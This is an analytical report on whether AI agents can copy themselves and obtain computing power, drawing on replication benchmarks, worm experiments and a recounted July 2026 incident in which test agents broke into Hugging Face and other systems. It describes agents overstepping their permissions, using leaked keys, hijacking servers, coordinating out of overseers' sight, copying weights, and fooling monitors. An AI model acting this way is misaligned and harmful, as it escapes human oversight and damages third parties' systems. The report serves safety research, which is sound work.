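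Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the security of model weights and the sandboxing of models among the company's defences. It argues that Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm from irreversible threats that arise in its own use of the models. It acknowledges, among other limitations, that models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes and may notice more often that someone is testing them. Anthropic's system card for the 5.1 models says the company raised its rating of catastrophic alignment risk to "low" because of recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests.

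This approach can consider evidence that a score on simplified tasks leaves out, including whether a model would try to escape, but outsiders can't tell in advance what finding would make the company hold a model back. A threshold that models had probably reached by 2025 would have made that argument public much earlier.

Less evidence is available about the other two companies. Live in the Future reports that OpenAI reclassified self-replication from a safety concern to a research topic, so that a model's ability to replicate would no longer prevent its release. The article doesn't identify the version of OpenAI's framework that made this change, and its mistake about Anthropic's dates is a reason for caution. Zhang and colleagues list Google DeepMind's 2024 framework among the company frameworks that had included evaluations of this kind, but that doesn't show how the company treats replication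 now.

### Who supplies the machine

SOCK does not test whether an agent can acquire compute or the money to buy it. Raizada and colleagues write that lasting replication would require both, but that this was too complex to simulate. They also criticise earlier experiments for paying too little attention to compute and its cost.

Their own test consists of five tasks, from duplicating the agent's code in the same folder to copying it into a neighbouring container, a closed-off environment on the same test network. Eight models passed 26 of the 40 combinations of model and task. The paper's overall score rewards speed and economy so heavily that it is a poor guide to which models did best. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last despite passing all five tasks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place after passing only two.

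SOCK's default limits give an agent about 1 GB of disk space and 10 MB of network traffic. That is far too little to pass a capable model between the containers, so the agent copies its harness and depends on a model running elsewhere.

Most of the other tests have the same gap.

| Test | Where the copy runs | How the agent gets the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Fudan University | A device that the agent can already reach | The researchers supply it |
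| AI Security Institute | A closed test network | The researchers supply it; separate tasks cover buying compute from simulated providers |
| Zhang and colleagues | A cluster that the agent already manages | The researchers supply it |
| Raizada and colleagues | A neighbouring container | The researchers supply it |

RepliBench comes closest to testing the supply of computing power, but its published examples involve buying it from a provider. Researchers have good reason not to test whether an agent could find unsecured machines in the real world, because they would have to let it break into strangers' computers. That is illegal and might cause the escape they were trying to study. They can put vulnerable machines on a closed network instead, but then they decide how many there are and how easy they are to find.

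These tests therefore estimate the chance that an agent succeeds once it has a machine. The scans and crime records give a rough idea of how many machines it might get. Suppose that an agent sets up a working copy with probability $p$ on each machine it controls, and that the attempts are independent. To have a 90% chance of at least one copy, it needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln(1 - p)}$$

machines. With a success rate of 5%, that is 45 machines. With the 46% that the best agents scored on replicating onto compute in 2025, it is four, and with 90% it is one. The scans suggested that an agent might take full control of 11 to 50 suitable Ollama servers. The agent with a 5% success rate would need nearly all of them even on the high estimate, while the 2025 agent would need only a handful.

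As agents get better at setting up copies, a shortage of unsecured machines would do less to prevent the first copy. It would still limit the number of copies, because each one needs its own machine. The calculation also overstates the weaker agents' chances of success. An agent that fails because it misunderstands a step will probably fail in the same way on the next machine, so trying another forty would mainly make it more likely to be noticed.

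## Experiments in which AI agents spread to vulnerable machines

Earlier experiments gave the agent access to a machine. In 2026, three groups of researchers instead told AI agents to break into computers with known weaknesses, which the researchers had set up mostly on closed networks. In two of the studies, the agents also had to copy themselves onto the machines they captured. The agents often succeeded, but the results depend heavily on how many machines the researchers set up, how vulnerable they made them and which ones they gave GPUs.

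Reviews of the evidence do not yet cover these experiments. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, published in October 2026, calls the evidence on autonomous replication speculative and conflicting. It considers two studies from 2025, Fudan University's and RepliBench, and argues that neither showed an agent replicating for long under realistic conditions, where it would have to acquire resources and evade detection. The newer experiments test whether agents can acquire machines, but not whether they can evade detection.

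### Breaking in and leaving a copy

Palisade Research published its study, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, in May 2026. In the basic test, an agent started on one computer and had to break into another and set up a model and a harness there. Palisade counted a run as a success only if the new copy answered requests. Nobody helped the agent during a run, but its instructions named the target. Every target had a suitable GPU, a single easy weakness and none of the usual defences.

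The open-weight models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models have no access to theirs, so they copied the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B, which takes up about 119 GB. Excluding runs in which the model refused the task, Claude Opus 4.6 left a working copy in 81% of its runs. GPT-5.4 did so in 33%, as did Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on one data-centre GPU. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, and its rate falls to 15% if refusals count as failures. The 33% rate is the better guide to a rogue agent, because such an agent has by definition not refused.

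| Model | Took full control of the target | Left a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% |

For the Claude models, taking control of a machine was easier than getting a copy working on it. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, took control of the target in all 36 of its runs but got a copy working in only two. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, got a copy working on 29 of the 35 machines it controlled, or 83%. The best agents of 2025 scored 46% on the hardest stage of RepliBench. The tasks differ, but the best models seem to have largely overcome the difficulty of setting up a copy by early 2026. A shortage of machines therefore matters more than it did in 2025, when most agents would have failed to set up copies on the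 machines they got.

Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab's *Science of Frontier AI Risk Evaluation and Discovery* argues that anyone reporting that a model "can self-replicate" should also specify the model, harness, environment, task and budget, along with the success rate. Without these details, separate results can be confused, as happened in coverage of the Palisade study. The model with the 81% success rate copied a different model's weights, and the run across four countries used Qwen3.6-27B, but the website Demystify wrote that the agents copied their own weights across four countries with a success rate of 81%.

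### From three hops to 13,000 copies

Palisade also tested whether a copy could make another copy. The researchers gave each successful copy of Qwen3.5-122B a new target with a different weakness. The success rate was 19% at the first hop, 9% at the second and 6% at the third.

The run across four countries used rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the first machine. It broke into the second, copied itself there and started the copy. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy did the same to the fourth. The three hops took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, and nobody intervened until the researchers ended the experiment. But the researchers had chosen the machines, planted a weakness in each target and arranged for each copy to find the next target. This was a single successful run,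 so it shows that such a chain is possible but not how often one would succeed.

According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, Palisade has published a simulator that extrapolates the laboratory results to the real world, at about 50 minutes per hop from one machine to the next. Demystify reports that the simulator can produce about 13,000 copies in 12 hours. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that there is an unlimited supply of machines as vulnerable as those in the laboratory and that nobody removes any copies.

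Even with those assumptions, the figure is high for the measured success rates. Suppose that each copy attacks one machine every 50 minutes and succeeds with probability $p$. Twelve hours allow 14 complete rounds, so one agent becomes

$$(1 + p)^{14}$$

agents. With a success rate of 81% that is about 4,000, and with 33% it is 54. Reaching 13,000 would take success on nearly every attempt, faster hops, or copies that attack several machines at once.

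A population descended from Claude Opus 4.6 could not sustain an 81% success rate either, because its copies run Qwen3.5-122B. If the original agent kept succeeding at its own rate and its descendants succeeded 19% of the time, there would be about 44 copies after 12 hours. A population growing fast enough to reach 13,000 in that time would also run out of machines within five hours, since the high estimate from the internet scans is about 50 suitable servers.

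### A week on a 33-machine network

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) studied how a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, spreads through a whole network. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so owners can stop them by repairing the flaws those attacks use. The researchers, most of them at the University of Toronto, built a worm in which a language model works out a different attack for each machine. They used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU with 80 GB of memory, and they did not retrain it.

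The worm ran on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines imitating a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices, in 15 trials of seven days each. On average, it correctly identified the weakness on 31.3 machines, gained full control of 23.1 and started a working copy on 20.4. It took about five days to reach half the network. The paper says the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure seems to be 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 machines whose weakness the worm identified.

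The worm gained full control of a machine in 44% of attempts, and most failures came from mistakes in carrying out a suitable attack. Repeated attempts made up for this, since other copies would try again after the first had failed. Once the worm controlled a machine, it set up a copy there 88% of the time, helped by tools the researchers had written after the model had trouble with installation. Three of the machines had flaws that became public only after the model's training ended. The worm could look up published information about these flaws, and it succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts.

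Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* quotes the computer scientist David Lie, who considers such worms especially dangerous because they can learn. Lie gave feedback on the paper, so he isn't entirely an outsider. In the experiment, the worm "learned" in that its copies kept notes and shared what they found, including stolen passwords. This can make later attacks easier, but the model's weights never changed, so the model itself didn't become more capable.

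Several times the agent also rewrote its own code after a failed attempt, so a limit built into the worm would have offered little protection. The researchers had expected to lose control of anything inside the virtual machines, so they put every safeguard outside them.

### Whose GPUs did the reasoning

In the main runs, all of the worm's reasoning ran on 30 GPUs that belonged to the researchers. The paper's abstract says that the worm runs on "stolen compute", which describes the design. A copy that captures a machine with a GPU is supposed to install the model there, and copies on ordinary machines then use that model for their reasoning. Five of the 33 machines stood in for GPU machines, but none of them had a real GPU in the main runs, because the researchers were running 15 experiments at once and didn't have enough hardware for each network.

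Every run therefore had the equivalent of about two GPUs throughout, whatever the worm captured. The copies also sent their requests through the machine where the worm had started, so disconnecting that machine would presumably have stopped them all. Guan and colleagues designed the worm to have no single point of failure, but these runs could not show whether the design works.

Guan and colleagues separately tested whether the agent could install the model on machines with real GPUs. Starting with full administrator access, it installed the model and launched a working copy in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). Copying only the harness worked in 30 of the 32. If the worm gained control of 70% of the GPU machines, as it did of machines in general, and then installed the model on 68.8% of those, it would end the week with two or three working GPUs of its own. That is close to the two it was given,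 but it would have had to capture them itself. The researchers acknowledge that a worm starting from one GPU might have spread more slowly.

The researchers did not vary the number of GPUs, so the study doesn't directly show how much the supply matters. The number of infected machines rose roughly in a straight line at first and then levelled off, whereas growth should accelerate when every copy independently makes more copies. A fixed supply of computing power for reasoning would explain the straight line, because twenty copies sharing two GPUs can't do more reasoning in total than five copies sharing them. Some machines were also harder to enter, which may have slowed the spread. If computing power was the main limit, a worm that captured real GPUs would start slowly and spread faster with each one.

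The worm used little computing power. It reached 16 or 17 machines in five days using two GPUs, which is 240 GPU-hours in total, or about 15 per machine. At $2 per GPU-hour, each new copy would cost about $30, and running both GPUs for a full week would cost $672. A person who wanted to launch such a worm could easily rent that much computing power, so stealing GPUs would mainly help them avoid leaving a payment record. A rogue agent that starts with no money would gain much more from stolen GPUs.

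### Getting into one machine

*The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* (Luo, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University, 2026) describes a much larger test of the break-in alone. The researchers gave 19 models the addresses of 300 target servers, one at a time, along with ordinary security-testing tools. Each server had one program with a known flaw and either one or three programs without known flaws. The model had to find the flawed program and gain the ability to run commands on the server. It did not have to copy anything or move on to another machine.

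The models' success rates ranged from 10.7% to 69.3%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, closely followed by Claude Opus 4.5. Kimi K2 Thinking, the best open-weight model, got into a little over half of the servers. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so today's best models would probably do considerably better. Success rates also correlated strongly with scores on a broad benchmark of general ability (0.83 to 0.89).

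The models had three tries at each server, each limited to about 40 minutes, and needed only one success. A score of 69.3% therefore corresponds to a success rate of between 33% and 69% on a single try. The rate would be 33% if all the servers were equally difficult, and 69% if the model either always or never got into a given server.

Increasing the number of secure programs on a server made little difference, which Luo and colleagues take as a sign that the models can handle some irrelevant software. But all 300 servers in the test could be broken into, whereas most machines on a real network are properly secured.

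### How rare weak GPU machines are

In all these experiments, vulnerable machines with GPUs were far more common than internet scans suggest they are on the internet. Every target that Palisade used was vulnerable and had a suitable GPU. All 33 machines on the Toronto network were vulnerable, and five of them (15%) counted as GPU machines. Exposed Ollama servers are more likely than most computers to have a GPU, but the scans found that only about 8% had the known flaw that would let an outsider take control, and 12.6% were running a model over 10 GB. If these two features are unrelated, about one server in a hundred has both.

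The effect on an agent is easy to estimate. If a share $d$ of the machines it meets are weak and have a suitable GPU, and it sets up a working copy on a share $s$ of those, it must on average go through

$$\frac{1}{d \times s}$$

machines for each copy.

| Setting | Weak machines with a GPU | Success on such a machine | Machines per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade, Qwen3.6-27B | 100% | 33% | 3 |
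| Toronto network | 15% | 48% | 14 |
| Exposed Ollama servers | 1% | 33% | 300 |

The Toronto success rate combines the results of a week of repeated break-in attempts with those of the separate GPU test. The last row uses Palisade's rate because nobody has tested agents on real servers, and that rate is probably too high.

If the agent spent 40 minutes on each server, going through 300 would take more than eight days, making the time per copy over a hundred times what Palisade measured. A competent agent could be faster, because it could dismiss most of the unsuitable servers quickly. But the estimate also assumes that the agent already has a list of exposed servers and wastes no time on decoys. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* similarly concludes in its limitations section that the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding GPU servers that are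 both reachable and poorly secured enough for current open-weight models to hack.

But the scans can't detect every GPU machine. Guan and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenue that the company shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years, most of them with at least 80 GB of memory. The estimate is probably somewhat high, because that revenue also includes networking equipment. If one in 100,000 of these GPUs were in a vulnerable machine that an agent could reach, that would be 150 to 200 GPUs. At one in 1,000, it would be 15,000 to 20,000, enough for the simulator's 13,000 copies if each needs one GPU. Both shares are guesses. Nobody has measured the true one, so the problem could be anything from a nuisance to a serious threat.

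### Would anyone notice?

A self-copying model has to send a lot of data to each new machine. Palisade says each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, and sending 119 GB in that time uses between a quarter and half of a gigabit connection throughout. Making 13,000 copies would mean moving about 1.5 million GB. Each new copy then keeps a GPU busy, and the agent has to probe other machines before it can attack them.

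Palisade agrees that these signs make detection possible in principle, but gives reasons to doubt that it would happen in time. Large transfers and busy GPUs are normal at companies that work with AI. The agents also moved the files and set up the copies differently from run to run, so there was no fixed pattern to look for. The median company takes ten days to discover an intruder, according to Mandiant figures cited in the paper, while a new copy appears within an hour.

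The ten-day figure comes from attacks by people, many of whom take care to use little of the victim's computing power. An agent that occupies an expensive GPU gives the owner more reason to investigate. But if owners did take ten days to remove each copy, even the slow agent that needed eight days per copy would meet the persistence condition, since copies would appear somewhat faster than owners removed them. It would no longer meet the condition if owners removed copies twice as fast, or if the share of weak servers were halved.

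The Toronto network had no antivirus software, active firewalls or monitoring, and every machine could reach every other one. Guan and colleagues call this layout a worst case. They also deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, and it left consistent traces that ordinary monitoring could detect. They warn that a future attacker could also use the model's reasoning to hide the worm. The worm spreads slowly enough to give defenders days to respond, compared with minutes or hours for older worms, but this advantage will shrink as models get faster.

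In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly points out that malware has been copying itself for decades. He says the new element is doing it with a local language model, which as far as he knows nobody has done in the wild. He also notes that Palisade planted the weaknesses. Palisade acknowledges this in its paper, and adds that real applications rarely store the login to their own server where Palisade's did. It responds that other research covers progress in breaking in, and that the paper's main contribution is what happens afterwards.

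In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts were more worried about criminals automating familiar attacks than about AI systems spreading on their own. The experiments support that view for now, since all the agents were following instructions to attack. Evidence on what models do without such instructions is more limited. Palisade cites an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35 to 80% of trials after researchers had trained it on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5%.

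### Exploits as the bottleneck for destructive worms

For worms that people launch to cause damage, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report for the think tank GovAI, identifies a different bottleneck, the need for powerful attack tools that it calls "elite exploits". These tools work against widely used software, give the attacker extensive control, and spread without anyone having to click on anything. WannaCry and NotPetya, which destroyed or locked data around the world in 2017, both used such tools, which had leaked from the US National Security Agency in April of that year. The report puts the damage at roughly $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya.

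Halstead and Righetti, and the security experts and forecasters they surveyed, broadly agreed that developing an elite exploit is much harder than any other part of making such a worm, often by a factor of ten or more. When respondents were asked to suppose that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop such an exploit within three months, their median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. The median expert expected AI to reach that level in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round, all before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and Halstead and Righetti now consider those dates conservative.

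This finding is compatible with a shortage of GPU machines being the main limit on self-copying agents, because the two kinds of worm need different things from the machines they infect. WannaCry was a small program that could run on almost any computer with the right flaw, so one excellent exploit gave it hundreds of thousands of machines within days. The Toronto worm used a variety of ordinary weaknesses, but it needed hours of GPU time for each machine and took five days to reach about sixteen. That pace would be enough for an agent that only aims to keep running, since it would need only a handful of GPU machines.

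An elite exploit would still help such an agent. If the exploit worked against software that is common on GPU servers, the agent could take over machines whose owners had installed every available update and left nothing exposed by mistake. The number of badly secured machines would then limit the agent much less than it limited the agents in these experiments.

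## Incidents in which AI agents used computing power they had not been given

In the experiments described so far, people told the agents to break into machines that researchers had prepared. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing did something similar without being told to, using a stranger's cloud container, other people's leaked keys and dozens of servers at the AI platform Hugging Face. This is the most detailed published case of agents gathering resources that nobody gave them. The agents were trying to pass a test, and no published account reports that they copied any model's weights. They used everything they took outside OpenAI as ordinary computing power, while their own models kept running on OpenAI's hardware.

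### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Some of the tasks are probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had solved before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and gave the agents no direct access to the internet.

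On 8 July, agents got online through an internal service that OpenAI provided for installing software. They also used it to leave each other messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), produced with Redwood Research, counts about 1,200 agents using it this way, of which about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% ran on an internal research model that OpenAI says it never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is sold to the public.

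METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They had already worked out how to produce the answer to any task, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had found it. Early accounts had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. OpenAI says that the attack did not raise the agents' scores.

### An open container on another company's cloud

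The agents' base outside OpenAI belonged to a customer of Modal, a company that rents out cloud computing. The customer had put an application online for CyberGym, a benchmark related to ExploitGym. According to Modal, anyone could reach the application without logging in, and the customer had designed it to compile and run whatever code people submitted. Modal says it does not open such services to the public by default. An agent came across the application on 9 July while looking for solutions to its task.

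The application was built to run strangers' code, but the agents also took full control of the container it ran in. Modal's technology chief told Axios that the customer's code had a vulnerability (*OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026). The agents did not get out of the container into the rest of Modal's platform or affect any other customer's work.

The internet scans described earlier would probably have missed this machine, because they looked for widely used programs such as Ollama and it was running one customer's own application. Its owner had also deliberately opened it to the public, so it wasn't neglected in the usual sense. The supply of ordinary computers that an agent can use is therefore larger than any count of exposed AI servers, though nobody knows by how much.

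*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's technical timeline, which describes the container as the agents' base for the entire campaign. The agents ran code on it, sent requests to other services through it, and used it to pass on results. None of the three companies reports that the container had a GPU or that the agents ran a model there. Among the four kinds of resource, it began as an exposed endpoint and became an ordinary computer under the agents' control.

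A container like this would probably cost a few cents an hour to rent, but the agents had no money. On 10 July, some of them tried to open accounts to get data on Hugging Face, but OpenAI told METR it had seen no successful attempt. The best agents of 2025 were good at getting compute from RepliBench's simulated providers, but on the real internet these much stronger agents relied on an open service and leaked keys. This is some evidence that unsecured resources matter to an agent without money, although the agents already had working keys when they tried to open accounts and may not have tried very hard.

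The agents' code first ran in the container at 08:30 on 9 July, about 32 hours after they got online. By that evening they could give the container commands directly. Hugging Face's record of the campaign ends on the afternoon of 13 July, so the agents could use the container for a little over four days.

These times can replace the invented ones in the earlier example of an agent that must find a machine before its developer stops it. Counting from 8 July, OpenAI took eleven and a half days to notice the activity that led it to stop the agents. If 32 hours and eleven and a half days were the averages, an agent would have about a 90% chance of finding a machine in time. If OpenAI had needed only a day on average, the chance would have been 43%. A single incident can't establish averages, and the agents were looking for solutions to a test when they found the container.

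OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of what models write while they reason. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. They broke in about 44 hours after they first ran code in the container. That alert could have prevented the break-in, but it might have come too late to keep the agents off Modal.

### Leaked keys and hijacked servers

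OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes two cases in which agents found leaked credentials. On 9 July, agents found a login in a public archive of pasted text. The login was for a stranger's account at a storage service, where the agents kept data and programs for the next four days. On 10 July, an agent found 14 keys to Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset on Hugging Face itself. All 14 keys allowed file uploads, and the agent posted them on the message board for the other agents.

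Thieves had apparently left these keys alone. Resellers of stolen AI access want accounts that pay for expensive models, and permission to upload files to Hugging Face is worth little to them. Agents may therefore face much less competition for low-value keys, which were all that these agents needed, than for valuable ones.

In a statement updated in late July, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services during the incident. The agents used one account as a relay and another for storage, and only read data from the other two. OpenAI also found that models had used a few more accounts during other evaluations.

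On 26 May, agents in an unrelated piece of research came closer to using a key to get computing power directly. They got online, found six leaked Hugging Face keys, and used a stranger's account to publish a small program on Hugging Face's hosting service that fetched web pages for them. It was working within an hour of their first upload, and they soon had another running under a different account. They were looking for a file that their task required but could not find it. The program contained neither a model nor a harness, so it could do nothing without the agents. But an agent that wanted to host its harness on someone else's account would take much the same steps.

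On 11 July, the agents used their Hugging Face keys, along with flaws in how the company processed datasets, to run commands on its servers. They reached 41 servers and, in under 13 hours, went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator access in several clusters. They downloaded four private collections of source code, some private data and many more keys. They also started their own containers on Hugging Face's clusters.

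| Resource | Owner | How the agents got it | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference for about 1,200 agents | OpenAI | OpenAI allotted it for separate tests | All of the agents' reasoning |
| One container on Modal | A Modal customer | The customer had left it open to the public | Running code, relaying requests |
| Hugging Face accounts | Individual users | 14 leaked keys | Uploading files |
| An account at a storage service | An individual user | A leaked key | Storing data and programs |
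| 41 servers | Hugging Face | A break-in | Collecting data and more keys |

Hugging Face hosts a large public collection of open-weight models, so agents that controlled its servers had easy access to model weights. Nobody reports that they tried to run any of these models. The servers they controlled were for processing datasets and may not have had suitable GPUs, so the incident doesn't show whether the agents could have set up a model there, though it does suggest that they weren't interested in doing so.

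### What ended the attack

Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators METR identified, stopped running around the start of 12 July. METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July, two days after detecting the attack, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face also revoked the stolen keys and rebuilt the affected machines.

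At that point Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, raised both a commercial model and an open-weight model as possibilities. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking about its own data. The companies realised the agents were OpenAI's on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face keys among its agents' stored files and Hugging Face recognised two of them.

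For nearly a week after removing the agents from its machines, Hugging Face could not get them shut down because it didn't know whom to ask, and they kept running inside OpenAI. If the agents had been running an open-weight model on hijacked GPU servers, Hugging Face would never have been able to get them shut down.

Like the attack tool that Sysdig caught on a stranger's server, the agents left a record on a machine that belonged to someone else. They had used the container on Modal as a free base for four days. Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from it and used them to reconstruct about 17,600 actions, which gave investigators an unusually complete account of what the agents did there.

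### Computing power inside OpenAI

The agents' most valuable resource was the inference OpenAI supplied. Each agent had a budget for one task, and the message board let them pool these budgets for projects OpenAI knew nothing about. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, the agent that started the board handed its work to another agent with the same task and a larger budget. That successor gave out hundreds of assignments. Agents also recruited others with nearly exhausted budgets to run experiments likely to ruin the recruits' own chances of passing.

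At the earlier price of $1 an hour, 700 agents would cost $16,800 a day to run, and a leading model would probably cost much more. The investigators spent about $400,000 in OpenAI credits on AI analysis of the records. An agent that had to steal inference on this scale from a paying customer would soon run up a bill large enough to get the key revoked. These agents were running in tests that OpenAI had budgeted for, so the cost did not expose them.

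OpenAI launched more batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, so the existing agents did not have to copy themselves either. Many of the new agents found the board and joined in. Of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack on Hugging Face began, over 90% took part. OpenAI was in effect supplying the new copies that the persistence condition requires, without realising what they would do.

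Later accounts suggest that the harness stayed at OpenAI along with the weights, since each agent stopped when OpenAI's run ended. A commenter on the incident had suggested that the harness left. Only the execution of commands moved outside OpenAI. This is the weakest form of independence from a developer, but it still allowed the agents to attack another company for days.

Hugging Face's countermeasures did not affect the next incident, on 19 July. Agents running on a different internal model found access codes that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's systems and used them to regain administrator access to the software service. They then took control of a research cluster that supported the virtual machines used in tests. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at noon that day, but staff did not begin stopping the tests until five and a half hours later. During that time, the agents read 956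 stored passwords and keys and started their own containers on the cluster.

This was a small, real example of a successor taking over from an earlier model. OpenAI had given the later agents the same kind of test, so they did not need to inherit the earlier agents' goals. The access codes alone let them start well ahead of where the earlier agents had begun.

OpenAI doesn't report that the agents started any models on the cluster. The losses it lists are code, data and credentials. The evidence that no model weights were taken comes from OpenAI's own investigation, which the security company CrowdStrike helped check. METR and Redwood Research did not examine how far the agents had penetrated OpenAI's systems, and the period they studied ended on 13 July, before the agents took over the cluster.

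Early on 20 July, staff removed six containers and 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked away the weights. Six days later it found one more version of the model still running, with little traffic. An employee had presumably started it for ordinary research, so it wasn't a rogue deployment. But OpenAI had missed it for nearly a week, even though it was responding to an emergency and searching its own hardware for a single family of models. A rogue deployment disguised as ordinary research might go unnoticed for longer.

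### A disputed case of cryptocurrency mining

In the OpenAI case, the agents used GPUs only through the inference they had been allotted. *Let It Flow* (2025), by researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba, reports a more direct diversion of computing power by ROME, an agent model trained partly by running code and being rewarded for completing tasks. During training, a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the researchers' servers. They concluded that the agent had opened a connection to an outside machine and had used GPUs meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had asked it to do either.

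There are reasons to doubt that the agent was pursuing money. Human intruders usually use hijacked GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, and the researchers first suspected a break-in or a configuration error. They changed their minds because the alerts coincided with periods when the agent was running code. The timing is good evidence that the agent's code triggered the traffic, but weaker evidence that the agent was trying to make money. A training system that runs many programs from public sources might run one with a hidden miner. Outsiders would need the agent's full records and the destination of any coins to settle the question.

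If the account is right, ROME, like OpenAI's agents, used its own developer's GPUs. Mining could also have brought in the income that METR's rogue replication scenario requires. But an agent benefits from mining only if it controls the account that receives the coins and can spend them, and nothing in the case shows that ROME met these conditions.

### Could agents keep running inside a developer?

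Before these incidents became public, METR had examined whether agents running on the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could set up a rogue deployment. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust.

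METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. They were good at long engineering tasks whose results are easy to check, but considerably worse at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. METR also tested the monitoring at Anthropic, where a researcher working inside the company disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The researcher would have been caught almost at once if the monitors had been reading the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning.

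The July incident fits this conclusion fairly well. On 27 June, an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents probing the internal network, and the staff decided to let the test continue. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken over the software service. They rebuilt it and restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were back online within about a day. The agents survived this routine clean-up, but not a company-wide effort that stopped the tests, blocked the routes they were using and eventually withdrew the model. METR had expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so its March finding offers little reassurance about December's models.

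For an agent built on a leading closed model, the developer's cluster is a far better source of computing power than any of the exposed servers found in the internet scans. The cluster already holds the model's weights and has GPUs that can run them, so the agent doesn't have to copy hundreds of gigabytes to an unfamiliar machine. In the scans, only a handful of exposed servers appeared to be running models of that size, whereas OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in these tests within a single week.

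Normal activity can also hide a diversion of resources. A company that runs tens of thousands of test agents will not easily notice that a few hundred are working on something else. Anthropic's argument that employees would investigate unwanted use of valuable chips applies to an agent that takes over idle GPUs, but is weaker when agents spend budgets the company has already approved.

A developer's cluster would give a rogue agent more computing power than a neglected server elsewhere, but the developer can turn the cluster off, so it is a bad place to hide once people are looking for the agent. The neglected server is outside the developer's reach. The two sources of compute are therefore only partial substitutes, and an agent inside a company would have most use for outside machines when it expected a shutdown. Even then, an ordinary container like the one on Modal wouldn't keep the agent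 running without a model running elsewhere.

### Gathering resources without wanting to survive

OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began acquiring access, information and credentials because these might help the group. Greenblatt likewise lists shared infrastructure and credentials among the reasons agents gave for joining the attack. Theorists have long argued that a system with almost any goal has reason to acquire resources. These agents did so for a benchmark score and showed no sign of wanting anything larger.

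The agents also showed little concern for their own survival. METR describes agents that volunteered for experiments likely to break or end their own runs, so that others could learn from the result. A rogue agent in the usual threat model would try to keep itself running. METR's earlier review found agents that routinely overstepped their limits or deceived people to finish hard tasks, but METR knew of none that, outside artificial scenarios, had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

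This is reassuring about the agents' aims in these cases but less so about the danger, because an agent that is only trying to finish a task may still gather keys and machines, and a long enough task would give it a reason to keep running. Some agents read the message board, described the activity as unethical and declined to take part, while others recognised that they were exceeding their permissions and continued anyway.

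Another case, involving online accounts, soon arose in tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had given agents open access to the internet and switched off some safety filters. Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that agents tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake online identities to press its maintainer to accept it. Willison notes that the attempts failed and that AISI knows of no harm.

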